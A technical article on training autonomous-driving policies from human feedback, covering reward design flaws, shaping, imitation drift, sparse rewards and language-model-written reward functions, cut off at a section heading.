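# Learning driving policies from sparse, subjective or delayed human feedback

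## Why driving is hard to reward, and what people can tell a learner

Learning to drive from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people supply some or all of the signal that measures how well a driving program drives. The program, called a policy, maps what the car observes to what it does, and is now usually a neural network. Engineers can train a policy to copy recorded human driving, or they can let it try things out and reward good results, and many current systems combine the two. Unlike copying, rewarding requires a definition of good driving, which has turned out to be hard to write. People can help by demonstrating good driving, scoring or comparing examples of driving, or taking over from the policy, but their help is scarce, depends on who gives it and often comes late.

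### A left turn as a decision problem

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) describes a policy trained in a traffic simulator to turn left across traffic at an intersection without lights. At each step of 0.2 seconds, the policy receives a state, here a bird's-eye grid of 18 by 26 cells in which every occupied cell holds the heading and speed of the car in it. The policy returns an action, which is either to wait for one, two, four or eight steps or to go. After "go", the car follows a fixed path to the other side and cannot stop. The simulator then moves the traffic and gives a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step that passes. A trial ends when the car gets across, when it collides or after 100 steps. The whole sequence of states and actions is called a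 trajectory, and a short piece of it is called a segment.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Most methods discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. The appendix of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, gives γ as 0.99 for this task. Without discounting, a car that gets across on its 26th step receives a return of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, a collision on that step gives −10.26, and waiting until time runs out gives −1. With discounting, the return for the successful crossing falls to about 0.55.

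Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Isele and colleagues used a variant called Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Repeated updates carry information about a collision back from the last decision to earlier ones. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later signal. After 250,000 simulated practice runs, the policy completed 99.99% of 10,000 test turns, taking 5.24 seconds on average, compared with 6.97 seconds for a hand-tuned rule based on time to collision.

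### Copying, and why copies drift

Behaviour cloning needs no reward. Engineers record what human drivers saw and did, then train a network to match the human action for each recorded observation. For the left turn, the network predicts from the grid whether the driver went or waited. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* calls cloning the dominant approach to training driving policies.

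The recordings mostly contain situations that competent drivers get into, and a cloned policy has learned nothing about the others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the resulting mistakes. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in states from the expert's own driving, the bound allows up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the Tε or so one would hope for. This is because a single mistake can put the car in a state that no recording covers, where it may go wrong on every remaining step. For a turn of 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1.

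Even the quadratic bound assumes a policy that usually picks exactly the expert's action, which is reasonable for a choice between waiting and going but much less so for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially in T, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances. The result holds for policies that are smooth, deterministic functions of the current state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Engineers had already been widening that range by hand for years. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early camera-to-steering network, trained on artificially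 shifted and rotated views to learn how to recover.

Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a policy on the expert's recordings and lets it drive. The expert then gives the right action for each state the policy reached, and the policy is retrained on the old and new data together. This process repeats. They tested it in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. More laps from the human expert did not help a cloned policy, which kept falling off because the laps were much alike and held few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap (about 1,000 labelled images) per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. The guarantee also improves, to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. For a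 slightly late start from the stop line, u is small. For pulling out in front of a lorry, u may be as large as the rest of the trial, and then the guarantee is no better than cloning's.

Drift persists in current systems, though unevenly. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) took two pretrained camera-based policies and trained each further by cloning recorded drives. For the first, TransFuser, the average gap between planned and recorded path over three seconds shrank from 4.34 metres to 0.60. This open-loop test compares plans with recordings without driving them. In a closed-loop test, where the policy drives and its errors affect what it sees next, its score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. A DAgger-style procedure from the same starting point reached 41.8%, using labels from a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for the human expert. Further cloning raised the second policy,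 VaVAM, from 3.9% to 25.2% in the closed-loop test, which Da Col and colleagues attribute to the policy adapting to the simulator's images and scenes. The DAgger-style procedure raised it further, to 37.1%. More cloning is therefore not always harmful, but a good open-loop score is weak evidence that a policy drives well.

DAgger also needs an expert to label any state on demand. Reinforcement learning does not need this expert but, as *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out, usually relies on a handcrafted reward.

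### Why nobody can just write the reward down

Distance from a human path is a poor substitute for a reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two plans can be equally far from the recorded drive even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. A proper reward has to measure what people want from a drive. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and explain why that is hard.

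Driving is hard to reward partly because so many things matter: progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Someone has to assign a number to each and combine the numbers into one. The left-turn reward has three terms. Isele and colleagues measured how long other cars had to brake for their car during testing, but the reward has no term for this, so a policy isn't directly penalized for forcing an oncoming driver to slow down.

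The weights are no more obvious than the terms. Isele and colleagues made a collision ten times as bad as a success is good. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2020), which also covers left turns, uses a penalty and a reward of equal size, with −4,000,000 for coming too close to another vehicle and +4,000,000 for reaching the goal. It also adds terms for speed, forward progress and reversing. The ratios between the weights matter far more than their absolute size, but they can't be derived from the manoeuvre itself.

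A driving reward has to balance the interests of passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and residents along the route, who want different things from the same car. That balance varies by region. There is also no settled way to tell whether a proposed reward serves these people well. Knox and colleagues found no research that measures this, and describe a common practice in which designers train a policy, look at how it behaves and consider what in the reward might have caused any problems.

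Driving is also hard to reward because much of a trip's value is known only at the end, when the car has or hasn't arrived. This makes credit assignment, working out which actions led to the result, difficult over minutes or hours of driving. Designers are therefore tempted to reward behaviour that seems likely to help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping: adding rewards that guide learning to those that measure the desired outcomes. It can change which policy earns the most reward.

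### What people can supply instead

A person who can recognize a good left turn may be unable to write a reward function for it. They can still demonstrate the turn, judge a learner's attempt or correct it, and each takes a different kind of effort.

The fullest answer a person can give is a demonstration, in which they make the turn themselves. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, place demonstrations among the kinds of feedback that demand the most effort. Demonstrations also require someone who drives well, and Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, add that even experts get tired or distracted. A demonstration also doesn't include the driver's reasons. If the driver let three gaps pass and took the fourth, the recording doesn't show whether the third was dangerous, uncomfortable, or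 fine and missed through inattention.

Giving live scores takes less skill. Someone watches the car as it drives and presses "good" or "bad", or moves a slider. They must keep paying attention, though, and a "bad" doesn't show which moment prompted it or what would have been better. Metz and colleagues note that if people choose when to respond, silence can be read as agreement, but it may also mean that the person looked away. Huang and colleagues object that a person who only evaluates does nothing to keep an exploring car out of danger.

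A person who has sat through a drive can rate the whole trajectory in a few seconds, say with four stars out of five, but the rating doesn't show which part went wrong. A turn with a well-chosen gap in traffic and a jerky exit may get the same three stars as one with a bad gap and a smooth exit. Two people may also give the same drive different ratings.

Comparisons avoid the problem of differing scales. The person watches two turns and picks the better one, which produces a preference label. They don't need to be able to make the turn themselves, which *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) stresses as an advantage over demonstrations. However, they must watch two clips to make one choice, and that choice doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether either turn was acceptable. With many such labels, one can fit a reward model, a learned reward function that tends to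 score the preferred drives higher.

In a takeover, a supervisor at the controls lets the policy drive and assumes control when they dislike where things are heading. The resulting feedback is part judgement and part demonstration. The supervisor must be a competent driver who stays alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, which probably makes this the most tiring of the five arrangements. Taking over also prevents anyone from seeing what the policy would have done next, which might have been to brake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this behaviour can only be estimated after an intervention, whereas it is available when corrections are made afterwards to a recording.

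### Sparse, subjective, delayed

"Sparse" can describe rewards or labels, and the two problems need different solutions. A sparse reward is zero on nearly every step. Without the penalty of 0.01 per step, the left turn's reward would be sparse, because it would be zero for up to 99 steps and then +1 or −10. The simulator would still compute it at every step of every trial. Sparse labels are human judgements that cover only a small part of what the policy does, as when an instructor watches 50 practice turns out of 250,000. The quality of the other 249,950 is unknown, and a program that scores them as zero will treat unwatched crashes as harmless. More instructors would help with sparse labels but not with a sparse reward, where every step already has its correct value and the difficulty is reaching the rare informative steps and working out which earlier actions led to them.

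A sparse reward can be enough if simulation takes little compute. Da Col and colleagues compared two policies with the same kind of network. The first was rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for collisions and leaving the road. The second was also rewarded for progress along the route. Their closed-loop scores were almost equal, at 97.4% and 97.7%, but the second drove further between infractions, 3.74 km against 2.66 km.

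Feedback is subjective when it depends on who gives it, even if everyone watched the same drive attentively. If one passenger wants a gap of at least four seconds before the car turns and another wants six, they will disagree about a turn into a five-second gap each time they see it. Random error can look the same in a table of labels, but it occurs when the same passenger sees the same clip twice and presses "good" once and "bad" once. Metz and colleagues distinguish variance in repeated measurements from real differences between sources, and they allow for a person's preferences to change during training. Averaging over more labels shrinks random error, but averaging the two passengers' preferences produces a five-second rule that neither of them asked for.

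Delayed feedback arrives after the action it concerns, for one of three reasons. First, the outcome may come late. Whether "go" was right becomes clear only once the car has cleared the oncoming lane or failed to clear it. Second, the person may react slowly. If a passenger presses "bad" one second after a lurch, the press comes five steps too late, and a program that doesn't correct for the delay will penalize whatever the car was doing by then. Third, the labelling may be slow, as when a reviewer scores Monday's turns on Friday. Even if those scores are assigned to the right steps, they can describe a policy that four days of further training have replaced.

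A passenger's star rating at the end of a trip has all these defects at once, which is one reason people confuse them, but each can occur without the others. If a simulator deducts ten points at the step on which the car cuts across the corner of the oncoming lane, and gives no other reward, the reward is sparse but immediate and objective. If an instructor checks only one turn in fifty, pausing the simulator at each step to record whether the car has crossed into that lane, only the labels are sparse. If the simulator instead pauses after every step of every turn until two passengers have scored it, the feedback is complete and immediate, but the passengers still disagree about the five-second gap. Finally, if an automatic check compares every step of every turn with the speed limit but returns the results a week later, every step has an undisputed label, but the policy that drove those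 turns is a week out of date.

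## Writing a driving reward by hand

A hand-written reward is a short formula, so before training a policy, anyone can work out on paper which drives would score well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to 19 publications. They studied ten of these most closely and wrote to the authors about missing details. The 2021 survey covers papers from 2017 to 2020, so its counts describe practice in those years.

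A reward that fails any of the first four checks below is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a reason to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Flaw |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive has the higher return | Flaw |
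| Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would reject | Flaw |
| Loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that raises their return | Flaw |
| Missing terms | The reward has no term for something people care about, such as comfort | Warning |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome, as when a crash penalty and a repair bill both cover the bumper | Warning |
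| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until a policy trained on it drove well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a drive | Warning |

Only one of the ten closely studied papers described its problem completely. Shaping was also common. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it, and two more arguably did. Some designers rewarded the car for overtaking, while others penalized it for changing lanes, for steering anything but straight or for having its turn signal on. These are rules of thumb about good driving, and they are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of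 the eight separated its shaping from the reward for desired outcomes.

A later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), criticizes published driving rewards for combining conflicting objectives poorly and ignoring the driving context, and calls for a framework for validating rewards. The problems therefore seem to have persisted after 2021, although these criticisms are weaker evidence than a new count would be.

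### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Two drives are enough to check a reward's preference order if everyone would agree which is better. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash had the higher return under seven of them.

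One of the seven, from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), shows how this can happen. Every tenth of a second, the car loses 0.1 points and gains points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5 points at 5 m/s. Above that speed, it gains fewer than 5. A collision subtracts 10 points. A car that drives at 5 m/s for ten seconds and then crashes ends with 100 × 4.9 − 10 = 480 points, while one that stays parked until the 50-second time limit ends with −50.

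The left-turn reward of Isele and colleagues was one of the two that passed. But ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a very low bar. Real trips carry a small chance of a crash, and what matters is how large a chance the reward makes worth taking. Suppose that a policy arrives on a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

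G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Rearranging gives the number of arrivals per crash at which the two balance:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(parked)].

Each arrival covers the whole trip and each crash covers half of it, so the break-even distance per crash is the trip length multiplied by (p/(1 − p) + 0.5).

Suppose a reward for a 1 km trip gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −200 for crashing. Driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability p of arriving satisfies p/(1 − p) = 200/100 = 2, so p = 2/3. That is two arrivals per crash, or 2.5 km per crash if a crashed trip covers half its distance on average. Any policy that drives further than that between crashes scores better than a parked car. Moving the break-even point to 100,000 km per crash would take 99,999.5 arrivals per crash, so the return for a crash would have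 to be −100 × 99,999.5, or about −10 million.

None of the nine rewards comes close to this. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash, by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers scores as well as a parked car. One of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, so real-world safety standards apply only to the other eight.

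The same calculation works for the left turn, where the undiscounted returns are −1 for waiting, 0.74 for crossing and about −10.13 for crashing halfway. Attempting the turn breaks even with waiting at 9.13/1.74, or roughly five, successful turns per crash.

A policy trained on this reward won't necessarily drive that badly. The policy of Isele and colleagues almost never failed a test turn, since a crossing without a crash always scores better than the same crossing with one. A weak crash penalty becomes a problem when the safer action loses points. The left-turning car loses 0.05 points by waiting one more second, and 11 by crashing instead of succeeding. Even if waiting would remove the risk entirely, the car scores higher on average by setting off at once whenever the risk is below 0.05/11, or about 1 in 220, which is a risk few passengers would take to save a second.

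### Why designers keep the penalty low

A realistic crash penalty could teach the car never to move. If the penalty is 10 million points, a policy that is early in training and crashes on one trip in ten averages about −1 million points per trip, while a parked car gets 0. Training then pushes the policy towards staying parked. That is correct while it drives this badly, but a parked car gathers no experience from which to improve.

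Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. A penalty that suits a beginner is too lenient for a skilled driver, and the definition of good driving shouldn't depend on how good the current policy is. They suggest starting from a better policy, which could be one already trained by cloning. Small changes can then make that policy safer, and training need not begin with a long run of crashes.

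They also suggest making the leniency temporary. The designer defines the true reward with a realistic crash penalty, but starts training with a much smaller penalty and raises it as the policy improves. In the example above, with a penalty of 200, driving beats staying parked once the policy arrives twice for every crash, while a penalty of 20,000 requires 200 arrivals per crash. Once the penalty reaches its full value, the policy is learning from the true reward alone.

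These replies are sensible but untested, and the survey lists a demonstration of this kind among its suggestions for future work. Even a good policy would also be hard to evaluate. At one crash per 100,000 trips, a batch of 10,000 practice trips contains no crash about nine times out of ten. The average return is +100 without a crash and about −900 with one. With a realistic penalty, the comparison between policies therefore depends on extremely rare events, and a learner would need an enormous number of ordinary trips, or a simulator that produces dangerous situations on purpose, to tell a safe policy from a slightly less safe one.

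### Shaping that cancels out

Some shaping can stay in place for good. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number to every state, such as how many metres of the route the car has covered. For each step from state s to state s′, the learner receives the true reward plus

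F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, all the terms between the first and last states cancel. For instance, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the next step subtracts it. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in every state that ends a drive, only −Φ(s₀) is left. No action can change where the drive began, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

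On the 1 km trip, arriving is worth 100 points and crashing −200. With a plain bonus of one point per metre, a car that crashes halfway ends with 500 − 200 = 300 points, more than the 0 points for a parked car. With metres covered as the potential and no discounting, the car still gains 500 points before the crash, but it loses them all on the final step because the potential drops to 0. The crash therefore scores the intended −200. A successful trip likewise loses its 1,000 points on arrival and keeps the 100.

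Points that are handed out and later taken back still help, because the learner updates its estimates after every step, long before the drive ends. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q estimates already include the potential. In effect, the designer supplies a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct that guess.

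Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a simulated humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics uses simpler shaping, without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight driving papers that used shaping, and none discussed such a guarantee.

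The best-known result of careless shaping is a car that drives in circles. If the car gets a point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can drive ten metres forward, loop back and collect ten points on every lap without arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in loops. A potential prevents this, because the car loses as many points for moving away as it gained for moving closer.

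Other loopholes are harder to see. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the suspicious behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour and comparing the two returns. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, but they found a mild one in the racing game, whose reward subtracted points for distance from the middle of the track. The reward's designers reported that the car always steered to stay in the middle, which kept it from taking the best line.

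Worse cases may be absent partly because the learners were limited. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found capability thresholds at which a learner's behavior changes suddenly and its true reward drops sharply. A designer who has tested a reward only on weaker policies may get no warning of the drop.

### Tuning until the policy drives well

Few designers derive their weights from an acceptable crash rate. Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until a policy trained on it was good enough. Trial and error is also common well beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this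 way.

Trial and error catches blatant failures, which may be why the driving papers contained no cars going in circles. But it fits the reward to the algorithm, settings and length of training that the designer used. Such a reward is overfit if another reward does worse in that setup but better across the full range of setups. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes its reward with one algorithm and then tests a second on the same reward, the first has an advantage.

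Booth and colleagues measured the effect in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team assembled 5,196 such rewards and ranked them by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones.

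They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this world. Of these, 68% overfit the reward to their own algorithm or settings. More worryingly, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted, even though the task was simple. Many had treated the reward as a grade for each situation. To an expert, "hungry but not thirsty" looks like partial success that deserves partial credit. But the algorithm adds up the credit over all 200 steps, and if the credit is large enough, the agent does best by staying at the water and never eating. A driving reward that gives credit for every step spent in lane carries the same risk, since the car can collect that credit without getting anywhere.

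Knox and colleagues defend trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to tune shaping rewards, which exist to help the learner, if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching a policy teaches them something about what they want. For example, a designer who sees the car brake late and realizes that this frightens passengers has good reason to add a term for late braking.

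The survey suggests expressing every outcome in money instead of guessing weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when weighing the cost of reducing small risks of death. If a trip is worth $10 to the people it serves, and deaths are the only cost, then driving breaks even with staying parked at one death per 1.16 million trips. Even with a price on every outcome, the designer must still decide what to measure. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway earns as much as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

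### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can now write reward functions and do much of the tuning. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) tested this on driving and let people choose among the results. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, including the car's speed, its distance from the middle of the road and its recent steering. In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python, and the team trained a policy on each. Ten people then compared pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and ticked boxes for what the car did well or badly, making about 1,400 comparisons in all.

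The comparisons gave each reward a rating under the Elo system from chess. Every reward starts at 1500. If reward A has rating σ_A and reward B has σ_B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

and A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating a favourite therefore counts for more than beating an outsider. In the next round, GPT-4 received some of the better rewards along with the comments on them. It either changed one term of a reward or combined terms from two. A new reward joined a group of earlier ones only if its rating was at least the group's average.

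In one example, the judges were happy with everything except the steering. The existing reward gave a bonus that shrank in proportion to the ratio between the variation in steering angle and an acceptable level. GPT-4 squared this ratio, so the penalty inside the formula fell from 0.5 to 0.25 at half the acceptable variation and rose from 2 to 4 at twice the acceptable variation. The new reward penalized small corrections less and jerking the wheel more.

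Hazra and colleagues recruited new judges for the final comparison. A human driver came first with an Elo rating of 1586, followed by REvolve at 1575, a version of REvolve without human feedback at 1529, and a hand-written reward at 1397. These ratings imply that judges would prefer REvolve's driving to that of the hand-written reward about 74% of the time, and to that of the version without human feedback about 57% of the time. Most of the gain over the hand-written reward therefore came from the automated search, and a smaller part came from human feedback. The team had tuned the hand-written reward with some care, trying 17 sets of weights for its four terms. These scored between 0.26 and 0.65 on an automatic measure of driving quality, while REvolve's best reward reached 0.84. Because training takes a lot of compute, these results rest on only two random seeds.

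The advantage shrank in heavier traffic. When the team trained new policies on the same rewards in a simulation with several moving cars, the policy trained on REvolve's reward lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the one trained on the hand-written reward and all 1,000 for the human driver. The team suspects that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars, which changing the reward alone would not fix.

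The winning reward also fails the test that compares crashing halfway with staying parked. Hazra and colleagues print its code, which sets a penalty of 100 for a collision and 10 for moving slower than 4.5 m/s. But the last line limits the total for any step to between −1 and 1, so a collision loses the car 1 point, once, while staying parked loses it 1 point on every step. A car that drives well for 500 steps and then crashes ends far above zero, while one that stays parked for 1,000 steps ends at −1,000. Training still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the drive and the car can earn no more points. The judges could hardly have noticed the problem from clips of the car driving. The prompt also asked for a car that stays as close as possible to the middle of the road, so the generated rewards included the researchers' own rule of thumb. *DriveMind* (2025), which uses REvolve as a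 baseline, calls REvolve's rewards unconventional but effective and warns that the generated code may be brittle or overfit.

Sony AI researchers have since reduced the human's role further. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rewards for winning races in a realistic racing game while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. A second model that can interpret video compared the trained policies, and a person commented only on the best one in each of four rounds. To save training time, the system also discarded rewards that ranked earlier drives differently from the second model. It compared the rankings using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

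With human comments, all ten runs produced a policy that stayed within the limits for time in contact with other cars and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of ten did. Three of the ten runs with human comments also beat GT Sophy, a superhuman racing policy with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. The video model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%). It had numerical data about the drives as well as video, and with video alone its agreement fell to 63%. One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, and racing has no pedestrians, so the result is little evidence of how the method would do on a public road.

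*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods for generating rewards with language models on simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. REvolve, used without human judges, did best overall. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, most of which brought no clear benefit, and then built two simple methods that did better than all six.

High scores often came with strange behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers from the study who rated them found all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small, with only two raters, but that robot's behaviour is clearly unacceptable even without a larger panel. Automated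 search makes the choice of measure more important because it is good at finding policies that score well on a bad measure.

Some newer systems use a model to score the driving directly, instead of hand-written reward code. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) calls manual reward design labour-intensive and error-prone, and takes part of its reward from a model that compares camera images with written descriptions. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to score driving. Reinforcement learning with those scores raised a policy's closed-loop driving score from 40.2 to 51.4, but some of the gain may come from the extra training, since the comparison is with the same policy before reinforcement learning. Designers can still test such a model by comparing its scores for a crash and a parked car, but if it ranks them wrongly, they cannot fix the error by correcting a line of code.

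## Learning from one signal at the end of a drive

A designer who distrusts rules of thumb about good driving can leave them out and reward only the outcome, for example by giving 1 point for arriving and 0 for everything else. This reward can't teach the car to stay in the middle of the lane when it should move over, because it doesn't depend on lane position. But the reward is sparse, so the learner gets feedback only once per drive.

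Suppose the car acts ten times a second, the discount factor is 0.99 and the destination is 100 seconds away. A one-point reward for arriving is then 1,000 steps off, so at the start of the drive it is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 points. The same reward at the end of a 26-step left turn would be worth about 0.77 points when the turn begins. A discount factor of 0.999 would raise the value of the distant arrival to 0.37 points, but each estimate of that value would have to average over 1,000 steps of other people's driving and the policy's own random choices.

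Q-learning and similar methods carry information about a reward backwards one step at a time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates these methods need can grow exponentially with the delay. A learner can instead wait until the end and credit every action with the return of the whole drive. That is quicker to compute but very noisy, because actions get the same credit whether they helped or not.

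Learning from a signal at the end of a drive requires the car to reach the end sometimes. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a real car taking random actions on a 250-metre stretch of road covered 7.35 metres on average before the safety driver had to step in. If takeovers came at a constant rate per metre, the chance of covering all 250 metres without one would be e^(−250/7.35), or about 1 in 600 trillion. A learner that starts with random actions and is rewarded only at the end of the road would in practice never receive a reward.

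### A day on a private road

Kendall and colleagues, at the British company Wayve, were the first to train a real car to drive by deep reinforcement learning. They avoided the unreachable goal by rewarding distance. At each step the reward is the car's forward speed, and the drive ends when the safety driver takes over, so the undiscounted return is the distance covered until then. Strictly speaking, this reward isn't sparse, because the car earns it whenever it moves. Kendall and colleagues call it "incredibly sparse" because takeovers, which separate good steering from bad, become less frequent as the policy improves, and this weakens the training signal.

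The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera and a speed limit of 10 km/h. Its policy took the image, the speed and the steering angle as input, and output a steering angle and a target speed. After each takeover, the driver put the car back in the middle of the lane while the on-board computer ran 250 updates, which took about 25 seconds. The driver could also delete a drive that had ended for some other reason, such as making way for another vehicle.

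After learning from raw images for 35 drives and 37 minutes, the car needed one takeover on the 250-metre route. When a second network compressed each image into a short code, the car completed the route without a takeover after 11 drives and 15 minutes. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. These are the best results for each method, and the settings came from earlier experiments in a simulator, so the 15 minutes exclude a good deal of preparation.

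Lane following suits this approach because a steering mistake shows up almost at once. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about half a percent of its full value. The reward doesn't include a destination, and they point out that a policy might learn to avoid harder manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic. It also doesn't use what the safety driver did after taking over, which later methods treat as training data. Longer drives with turns and other cars needed more feedback than distance alone, and most of the work moved into simulation.

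### Easier goals first

One way to make a sparse reward easier to learn from, without changing the reward, is to start with a nearby goal and move it further away as the car improves. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) gave a car in the CARLA simulator 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. The goal started one metre away, close enough for the car to reach by accident. Each success moved the goal a metre further away and each failure moved it a metre closer, until the car reached a goal 100 metres away. A policy that can already drive 59 metres has only a little more to learn when the goal moves to 60.

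The team trained separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right, and a navigation system switched between them at junctions. Each policy took an overhead navigation map, the car's speed and the goal as inputs, and needed fewer than 600 drives to train. On roads it hadn't trained on, the system reached 82% of goals at 100 metres, 66% at 200 and 41% at 300.

Three details made this work, and none is part of the reward:

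- Without the rule that moves the goal closer after a failure, success at 100 metres fell from 82% to 2%.
- The time limit grows with the distance, from 10 seconds to 40. With a fixed limit, success at 100 metres was zero.
- The car has to cross a finish line within one metre of the goal to either side and within 15 degrees of the road's direction. Without this condition, success was 11%.

These details can influence the driving as much as a reward term would. The time limit was in effect a speed target. Covering 100 metres in 40 seconds requires an average of 9 km/h, and the policies learned to average 10.5 km/h.

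The cars also learned to cut corners. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an advantage of sparse rewards, because a penalty for distance from the lane centre would have ruled out the faster line, but they concede that it breaks traffic rules. A reward that ignores lane position doesn't enforce lane laws either. The roads also had no other users. Distance measures a goal's difficulty well on an empty street, but in traffic a 20-metre goal across a busy junction may be harder than a 200-metre goal down a quiet road, so designers would need another way to rank goals.

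### Demonstrations as a starting point

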